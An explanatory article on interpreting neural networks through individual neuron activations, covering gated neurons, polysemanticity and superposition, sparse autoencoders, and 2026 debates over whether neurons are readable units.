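# Explaining neural network behaviour from neuron activations: what activations show, how far they track outputs, and where they mislead

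## What a neuron's activation is and why it changes with the input

An artificial neural network is a program that transforms numbers through a series of layers. The input numbers represent an image or a piece of text, and the output numbers are scores for possible answers, such as the name of a scene or the next word. Each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers and combines them into one, called its activation.

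Researchers who want to know why a network gave a certain answer often start from these activations. For example, they might find a neuron that outputs a high number on pictures of snow and propose that it has something to do with the answer "ski resort". They are sometimes right, but it depends on exactly what they are claiming, which is easier to see once we know how an activation is calculated.

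### One neuron by hand

The standard neuron computes

activation = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each of them. The product w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. The bias b is a constant added to that sum, and the activation function f is a simple nonlinear function applied to the result. ReLU, a common choice for f, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets w and b, and after that only x changes.

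Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, use a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias. For the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 it gives

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

The sum is positive, so ReLU leaves it as it is. Now keep the weights and change the inputs to 0.6, 0.4 and 0:

(0.34 × 0.6) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0) = 0.196

Nobody touched the neuron, yet its activation fell by about 70%, because the input with by far the largest weight dropped to zero. A bias of −0.3 would make the contrast sharper. The sums would become 0.366 and −0.104, and ReLU would turn the second into 0. The neuron would then fire on one input and not on the other. ("Fire" is loose talk for an activation well away from zero. There is no agreed cut-off.)

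The researcher Chris Olah, in an informal note on reverse-engineering networks, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. A neuron is then something like a variable. People who study behaviour on a particular input look at activations because the weights are the same for every input and so cannot alone account for the difference between two answers.

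### What the next layer receives

The neuron above belongs to a layer of three. On the first input, the layer outputs 0.67, 1.57 and 0, and the next layer receives only those three numbers. In a plain network like this one, where no connections skip a layer, a full layer's activations contain all the information about the input that later layers can use.

One neuron's activation does not determine what the next layer computes. If the same layer receives the inputs 1.96, 0 and 0, the first neuron again outputs 0.67, but the second outputs 0 instead of 1.57. Someone who recorded only the first neuron would see no difference between the two cases, even though the next layer receives quite different numbers and may well produce a different answer. This is the most basic reason why a single activation only partly tracks a network's behaviour, and it applies however easy the neuron is to interpret.

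Many image networks are convolutional, which means that a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole image. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so it produces a map of numbers instead of one number. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a channel and reserve "neuron" for one position in it, while others call the filter itself the neuron. From here on, a neuron in an image network means a channel. Its activation at one position shows how strongly the filter responds to that patch of the image. To get one number for a whole image, a researcher has to summarise the map, for instance by its average or maximum.

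### Neurons in a language model

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

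r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the vector after layer i, a(i) is the output of that layer's attention block and m(i) is the output of its MLP. The running sum r is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often use the gap between two logits as their measure of behaviour. After "The parents", for example, Arora and colleagues would compare the logit of "are" with that of "is".

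Later layers of a transformer receive all their input from the residual stream, the running sum of the original token vectors and everything that earlier blocks added. They therefore depend on the whole stream across all tokens, not just on one MLP's activations.

The neurons sit inside the MLP. In older transformers they follow the equation above, with ReLU or a smoother relative of it as f. Most newer ones use a gated design. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these blocks, the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. A gated neuron has two lists of input weights where the older kind has one. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, give the contribution of one neuron to the residual stream as

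Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

The vector x is the MLP's input, which comes from the residual stream. The first factor, the gate, uses the function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. The second factor, which many papers call the up-projection, is a plain weighted sum. The neuron's activation is the product of these two factors. The last term, w_out, is the neuron's output vector. It is fixed after training, so the input changes only how much of it the neuron adds.

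A gated activation can be negative, which a ReLU activation never is. A few made-up values show how:

| w_gate·x | w_in·x | Swish(w_gate·x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| −2 | −1.5 | −0.24 | 0.36 |

A neuron with a negative activation still contributes, by adding its output vector with the sign reversed. If that vector raises the logit of "again" by 0.5 per unit of activation, the activation in the top row adds 1.32 to the logit and the one in the next row subtracts 1.32.

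Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the direction for "again", while both sets of input weights match the opposite direction. On about 20 million tokens of text, the gate was positive and the other factor of the activation was negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron was pushing "again" down. This is surprising because the two sets of input weights resemble each other, so one would expect the two factors to share a sign and the activation to be positive most of the time. The easily interpreted cases were the 17% in which both factors were negative. Among these, the largest activations occurred where "again" was the right next token or a plausible one, such as after "once". A researcher who collected only the largest positive activations overall would have found "door" and the end of "volcanoes", and no pattern.

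Researchers can find out what an output vector does by multiplying it by the model's final matrix, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) explain in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. A negative activation reverses this. The method needs no input text, but it leaves out whatever later layers compute from the neuron's contribution. This omission is small for a neuron in the last layer and potentially large for one near the start.

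The MLP's output is the sum of such contributions over all its neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) gives the same sum for models trained on protein sequences, so the definition is not limited to language models.

One neuron usually accounts for very little of the sum. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs to zero on every pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% still comes to 320 neurons per layer for each token, as the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) points out in a follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The follow-up applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models.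 Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. On these figures, an explanation that names one neuron covers only a small part of what a layer passes on.

### Why activations became the material of explanation

Activations differ between inputs and later layers compute from them, so, as Feucht and Bau put it, it stands to reason that individual neurons might be meaningful variables for the rest of the network. But nothing in the arithmetic requires a useful variable to be one that a person can name.

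There is also a practical attraction, which neuroscientists have reason to envy. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that a brain scan typically averages hundreds of thousands of neurons within 27 cubic millimetres of tissue, whereas a researcher with a copy of a language model can record each artificial neuron's activation directly. Anyone can run the same input again and get the numbers again, up to rounding. (This requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send it text and read the replies sees no activations.)

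Neurons are also already part of the model, whereas several rival methods first train a second network to re-express the activations in other units, or need labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, list the lack of extra training or labels as a reason to try neurons for detecting harmful text and steering models. Arora and colleagues give a reason to read neurons before the MLP's final projection rather than after it. The activation function and the gate act on each neuron's number separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them. The projection then sums all the output vectors, and the separate numbers are lost.

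The convenience of studying neurons isn't evidence that they are the right unit of analysis. Many researchers moved away from them because some neurons are polysemantic, firing for several seemingly unrelated things, and because of the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, known as superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that the field misread the original evidence for both polysemanticity and superposition.

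### Three claims that are easy to run together

If someone calls a neuron "the snow neuron" and says it explains why a network labels a photograph "ski resort", they could mean at least three things.

- **A claim about firing:** the neuron's activation is high when there is snow in the picture. To check it, a researcher needs only inputs and activations.
- **A claim about association:** the neuron's activation tends to be high when the network's score for "ski resort" is high. To check it, a researcher records outputs as well and computes a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line.
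- **A claim about cause:** the neuron's activation raises the score for "ski resort". To check it, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens. The usual way is ablation, which means replacing the activation by a fixed value such as zero or its average.

Feucht and Bau recount a causal test on a scene classifier in which removing a single channel that corresponded to snow lowered accuracy on "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. Evidently the channel mattered for that class but the network did not rely on it alone, since it still recognised most of the ski resorts it had recognised before.

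A neuron's activation can correlate with an output score that the neuron does not affect. Suppose two neurons always fire together on snow. One has an output weight that raises the "ski resort" score, and the other has a weight of zero on everything that leads to that score. Both correlate with the score equally well, so recording their activations cannot show which one affects it. Ablating each neuron will show this, and inspecting the weights may. A neuron can also affect the score without correlating with it. If its activation is 3 on every input, it adds the same amount to the score each time, so removing it would change every output, but it correlates with nothing because it never varies.

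A correct description of when a neuron activates can also miss what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by its inputs, even though it has the same effect on the output in both settings. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), Gerstner and Schütze compare each neuron's input weights with its output weights to see whether the neuron alters a direction that it also detects. They say that most neuron studies look only at what causes a neuron to activate.

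A neuron's effect on a particular output depends on its activation, its output vector and what later layers do with the result. A neuron with an activation of 10 has no effect on "ski resort" if its output vector has no bearing on that phrase. Even careful writers conflate a neuron's activation with its effect. Keller and Eisenmann, for example, write that high activations correspond to a higher impact on later layers and the output. This has support as a rule of thumb, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But that finding is about the model's predictions overall, not any particular output.

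## Choosing the unit: neurons, directions or learned features

To explain a network from its activations, a researcher first has to choose a unit to measure. A single neuron is the obvious choice, but a researcher can also measure the activation along a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. If two neurons output 5 and 10, and a direction gives them the weights 0.8 and 0.6, the activation along that direction is (0.8 × 5) + (0.6 × 10) = 10. Even a layer of two neurons has infinitely many directions, so the hard part is picking good ones. A common method is to train a second network to find them, and the directions it finds are called learned features.

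From about 2023, much of the field worked with learned features and treated neurons as too mixed up to interpret. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this was a mistake.

### Why the neuron axes might be special

A neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. It isn't obvious that this direction should mean more than any other. The main reason to expect it to is that the activation function acts on each neuron's value separately, so its effect depends on which directions are the axes.

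Rotating a layer's values before applying ReLU can give a different result from rotating them afterwards. For example, if the weighted sums in a layer of two neurons are (3, −1), ReLU turns them into (3, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), then gives (0, 3). If the quarter turn comes first, it gives (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. This is why we can't apply an arbitrary rotation to a layer's neurons and keep the same network by adjusting the weights on either side. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes determined by the architecture.

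The residual stream has no preferred axes. Blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the stream and those matrices to match would leave the outputs unchanged (setting aside some details of normalisation). There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something on its own.

ReLU can also lose information when unrelated concepts share a neuron. For example, one concept might add 1 to the neuron's weighted sum while another subtracts 2. When both are present, the sum is −1 and ReLU outputs 0, so the output no longer shows that the first concept is present. Training should discourage this sharing if the first concept matters to the answer, but much less so if the two concepts never occur together.

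The architecture makes readable neurons plausible, but whether they exist has to be tested. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. Both sets looked about equally coherent to them, so they concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole rather than in the individual neurons.

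In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the distinct concepts that a layer's units matched. They used images in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and colours, and measured how well each neuron's activation map overlapped with each marked concept. They then repeated the count while rotating the layer by increasing amounts. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell as the rotation increased, even though the rotated layer held exactly the same information.

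These results conflict less than they seem to, because a random direction can have top images that look alike and still match no marked concept closely. But the count only includes concepts that somebody thought to mark, and neurons that beat random directions could still do worse than other directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports such a case in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, were better than its neurons at reflecting what the network computes and were easier for people to understand.

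A neuron's activation is a number the network actually used, so using neurons as the unit avoids the error that learned features can add. A description of a neuron may still be wrong.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

The best-known argument against using neurons as the unit is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When such a neuron fires, a researcher learns only that one of several things may be present.

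Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. People often run them together. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways to have the first without the second, and the simplest needs only two features and two neurons. Let the first feature produce the activations (0.71, 0.71) and the second (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron fires equally for both, so it is polysemantic. But the overlap between the two features, their dot product, is (0.71 × 0.71) − (0.71 × 0.71) = 0. There are no more features than neurons, and a rotation by 45 degrees would separate them perfectly. (The other two ways involve nonlinear representations and compositional ones.)

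Superposition requires more features than dimensions. Take three features and only two numbers to hold them, and spread the features out evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of A and B is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, and the other pairs give the same result. A later layer can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the two numbers with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

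| Features present | The two numbers | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so two numbers store three features without loss. With two present, each comes out at half strength, and with all three present, they all come out as zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. It also makes the individual numbers hard to interpret. The first number is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so it doesn't represent any single feature.

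Random directions interfere much less when there are more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, so a network could use a great many of them before interference became serious.

In the example, the two stored numbers stay unchanged until a later layer reads them, as in the residual stream. If they had to pass through ReLU, as they would in ReLU neurons, C would become (0, 0) and disappear. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this sort of difference generally, with something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. One reason given is that the residual stream needs compression much more. (Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each MLP but a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.) Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference,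 and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

Linsefors also points to VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's parameters into subcomponents. VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, but this evidence is only as strong as VPD's ability to find every subcomponent. Linsefors states the whole position as a belief about well-trained networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity has no need to compress. If the position is right, some of the old disagreement came from people looking at different parts of the model.

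### Learned features and their faults

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are a response to superposition. An SAE is a small second network that takes a vector of activations x, turns it into a longer list of feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

In the standard version, training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the numbers in f. The penalty pushes most of f to zero, so each input activates only a few features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Suppose an SAE's encoder and decoder both used A, B and C from the three-feature example above. Given (1, 0), it would compute f = (1, 0, 0) and rebuild the input perfectly. Given A and B together, it would rebuild both at only half strength.

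That shortfall is reconstruction error, and in real models it can be large. A comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that inserting a leading SAE into a language model's residual stream usually made its next-token predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That estimate is for one SAE in one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs.

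On this account, so few people noticed the damage partly because of how papers reported it. A popular measure, loss recovered, compares inserting the SAE with zeroing the activations. Suppose the model's loss, its prediction error, is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations zeroed and 2.5 with the SAE inserted. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, but the remaining gap of 0.5 can separate a strong model from a much weaker one. In reply to Bushnaq, the commenter leogao called the measure wonky and supported the comparison with compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the point seemed true but said that the right conversion into compute is hard to find. SAEs have changed since 2024 and the penalty may have shrunk, but an explanation in SAE features still explains the reconstruction x̂ rather than the activations x that the network used.

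A second fault is that the number of features partly reflects the size of SAE the researcher chose. If the researcher trains a larger SAE on the same activations, one feature often breaks into several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas, full stops and brackets, and neither set of features is wrong.

Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose a model has two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, one for "begins with S" and one for the word "short". The activation for "short" is the sum of the two. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction would activate both at strength 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. It could also learn a single feature pointing along the sum, which has length √2. That feature rebuilds the same activation at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41 with no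 loss of accuracy. The sparsity penalty is meant to make features clean, but here it favours a solution in which the "begins with S" feature doesn't activate on "short". Someone who looked at that feature's strongest examples would see only words beginning with S, call it an S detector, and miss the exception.

Learned features, like neurons, rest on the assumption that a direction has one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested two versions of this assumption with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of the vector, adding more of the vector should give more of the same behaviour. But Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In the second experiment, Hewitt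 found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated one.

Hewitt's experiments show that we can't assume a direction keeps the same meaning at every strength, though Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. Hewitt optimised these vectors to change meaning with strength, so the directions a model uses in ordinary operation may be more consistent. Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to call SAE directions or averages of activations more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" so that it excludes the counterexamples. The finding matters for neurons too, because a neuron adds the same output vector at many different strengths.

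*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that explains a whole residual-stream vector at once, without using a list of units. One copy of the language model turns the vector into a passage of text, and a second copy turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

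When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, converted it back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations, which changed the rhyme in roughly half the attempts. But the explanations also contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was more reliable than the specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The method is useful for forming hypotheses about an activation vector, but it doesn't identify which neuron, if any, was responsible.

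### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata helped to create the case against using neurons as the unit of analysis. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1 that first illustrated superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In October 2026 he published an essay arguing that they had misread it. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and benefits commercially if networks turn out to be readable. Goodfire also published the November study of neurons discussed below.

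The original interpretation was that the network had stored the car among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common. If so, other V shapes should also activate the neuron, which the old account doesn't predict.

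His more substantial evidence comes from retraining. When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He has since trained versions with the same amount of data and the same model size, but with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in these versions easy to interpret. He also varied the size over a 300-fold range. If networks resort to superposition when they run out of neurons, the smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which the larger networks split among several more specific neurons.

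The size experiment is some evidence against the idea that crowded networks naturally develop superposition. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store vast numbers of facts and phrases. It also used a different architecture, so it can't establish what was happening in the original network. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original design, followed its least legible neurons through training and saw their responses spread to what he considers reasonable neighbouring features.

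He calls this pattern recursive generalization. One neuron began as a detector for "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. The last two triggers can seem unrelated to the first in the finished neuron, but its training history would show the small steps that connect them. The idea is appealing but could explain too much, since enough small steps can link almost any two triggers. It explains a particular neuron only if the steps appear in order during training.

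The reported interpretability of neurons in language models has risen sharply. Cammarata recounts that a 2023 study of a one-layer model gave its median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project he started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B classifies about 90% of neuron poles as having one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron has two. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

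These studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have improved. Cammarata says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. He also reports that a tool that looked only at the preceding text had given this neuron unrelated jobs, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

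Africa (2026) summarises the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* and lists the finding that SAEs mostly rediscovered existing neurons. If this holds widely, using an SAE adds reconstruction error for little benefit.

### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Cammarata calls his essay informal and presents it as a working hypothesis. The Goodfire study that followed in November is more systematic. Tigges and colleagues set out three results that would have counted against neurons as the unit: that single neurons rarely play an identifiable role, that each fires strongly on inputs too varied for any short description, or that no description is precise enough to predict the firing. They then tested for each in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

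In the first test, the pruning experiment, the model did almost as well with the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its expert MLPs set to zero. This supports concentrating on strong activations, but it doesn't show that a strong activation has a simple meaning.

The second test addresses that by comparing firings by their causes and effects instead of by how similar the texts are. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons it affected. These connections form a small network called a subcircuit. They cluster a neuron's subcircuits, and each cluster is one mode of the neuron. Two texts on different subjects can fall into the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron for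 Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important firings fall into a few groups that people can describe. They tested such descriptions by using them to predict when neurons would fire. They also included random directions as a baseline, a new form of the comparison from the 2013 dispute. The baseline matters because a clustering method can produce a few neat groups from almost any unit, so a small number of groups favours neurons only if random directions do worse on the same measure.

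Modes are probably a better unit than whole neurons for explaining behaviour. "The Colorado neuron fired" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies the mode, such as its tornado mode. An activation of 6 looks the same in either mode, so the researcher also has to check the neighbouring neurons to identify the mode.

In the follow-up, inneratom-ai points out that the 92.2% sparsity figure excludes the shared expert, an MLP in the same model that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12%, which is still sparse, but less so than the original 7.8%.

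In mixture-of-experts models, a component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives. In two such models, inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons looked unusually selective when measured on the tokens the router sent them. But the neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped by k-means, a standard clustering method, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. It is unclear whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used, since its routing depends much less on what the token is.

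### Reading what a neuron writes

Goodfire and Cammarata mostly ask what happens when a neuron fires. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, approached the old objections by looking instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

Reading an output vector requires translating it into words. Multiplying it by the model's final matrix ignores what later layers do, so Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this method in July to find the concepts that a model is poised to put into words.

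A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one slightly changes each number in the residual stream at layer l. These slopes differ from one text to another, so the method averages them over many prompts and token positions:

J(l) = average of ∂r(final) / ∂r(l)

token scores = W_U · J(l) · w_out

W_U is the model's final matrix and w_out is the neuron's output vector. The averaged Jacobian approximates how the later layers transform this vector, and W_U turns the result into one score per token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which applies the J-lens to other kinds of directions, describes two ways to read such a vector. One is to rank the tokens by score and look at the top and bottom of the list. The other is to find a small set of token directions that approximately add up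 to the original vector.

Averaging over texts can hide a neuron's effect. If later layers turned a neuron's output into support for "John" on half of all texts and into equally strong opposition on the other half, the average would be zero, and the neuron would appear unrelated to "John". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that the J-lens expresses everything in single tokens and works best in the middle of a model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the useful range ran from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The lens gave noise at earlier layers and only reproduced the output at later ones.

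The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel is in layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it produces "John" by subtracting its output vector. Anyone who collected its largest positive activations would be studying cases where the gate was closed.

A neuron has only one output vector, but that vector could promote two unrelated groups of tokens together. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have two meanings without raising this figure if it promotes one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, because it never adds both at the same time.

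This only partly answers the complaint about polysemanticity. The "John" neuron fires in unrelated settings, so its activation is still an ambiguous sign of what the text is about. That ambiguity hardly matters when explaining why the model produced "John", because the neuron does the same thing in each setting.

Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from one layer to the next, so that a vector meaning "John" in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20. The finding is plausible because a vector written to the residual stream stays there unless another block cancels it. A stable meaning also makes neurons in different layers easier to compare, since two neurons that write similar vectors are probably promoting similar things. The third objection they examined,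 that facts are spread over many neurons, belongs with explanations that use sets of neurons.

### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew much enthusiasm and some sharp replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work internally, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

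Potts's criticism is fair for the audit of Qwen3-32B, which is preliminary and depends on judgements about what counts as one job. It is less fair for the work on retrained image models, which was an actual experiment. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be true, because Hilton's is about understanding a model's inner workings as a whole and Cammarata's is about how many neuron poles have one main job. Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how the neurons together produce an answer. By inneratom-ai's measurement, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to stay within the 2.9% limit on added error. Even with a perfect label for every one of them, somebody would still have to work out the computation.

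*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the separate problem that Goodfire's results depend on the texts used to obtain them. People want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, but a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may behave differently on the text that worries them. The post proposes trying several kinds of text: new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strange tokens known to disrupt models, system prompts and similar documents that get special emphasis in training, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It also suggests testing whether any explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

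This objection is hard to dismiss. A count of modes misses any mode that never occurs in the sample, and a neuron with one mode on ordinary text might have a second that appears only in response to a jailbreak. Goodfire used a corpus of 10 billion tokens for part of its work, but its researchers wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in that corpus. This supports their descriptions, but it also shows that the corpus did not cover the neurons' full range. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% is likewise a rate among the cases they sampled.

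However, this is not a reason to go back to SAEs, because their features come from training on a particular collection of activations, and a poor choice of text can leave a feature out altogether. With neurons, a poor choice of text leads to a wrong description, but the next researcher can still test the same neuron on better text.

There is also a practical argument for starting with neurons, even if some of them stay ambiguous. J Bostock noted in a reply to Africa that readable neurons would let researchers trace circuits in the original network without first training transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate whole MLPs. This argument applies only to the MLPs, because attention and the residual stream have no equivalent set of privileged units. Even Goodfire doesn't propose to read everything through neurons. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in Cognitive Revolution's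 *Thinking in Silico* that he expects to read the MLPs more or less as they are, but to use parameter decomposition for attention. For the residual stream, he expects to use a method that finds small groups of dimensions, because a concept such as a rabbit may take up several at once.

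## Finding the inputs that make a neuron fire

After choosing neurons as the unit of analysis, a researcher has to find which inputs make a particular neuron fire. These inputs can come from an ordinary dataset, a collection that people have labelled, or an optimiser that generates them. Most methods concentrate on a neuron's highest activations, which is a bigger limitation than it sounds.

### Recording activations over a dataset

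The usual first step is to run the network on many inputs and record every neuron's activation, which takes one pass per input.

Storing every activation can be impractical. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied language models with up to about 524,000 MLP neurons, and recording all of those over 300 million tokens would produce about 157 trillion numbers. It is more practical to keep each neuron's strongest examples, a histogram, or a random sample. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used a random sample, recording activations at one random position in each of a million images. All of these records cover only inputs in the dataset.

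In image networks, the ranking of images depends on how one reduces a channel's activation map to a single number. Suppose a channel outputs 10 at a single position out of 49 in one image and 0 at the rest, and outputs 1 at every position in another. The first image ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), but the second ranks higher by average (1 against about 0.2).

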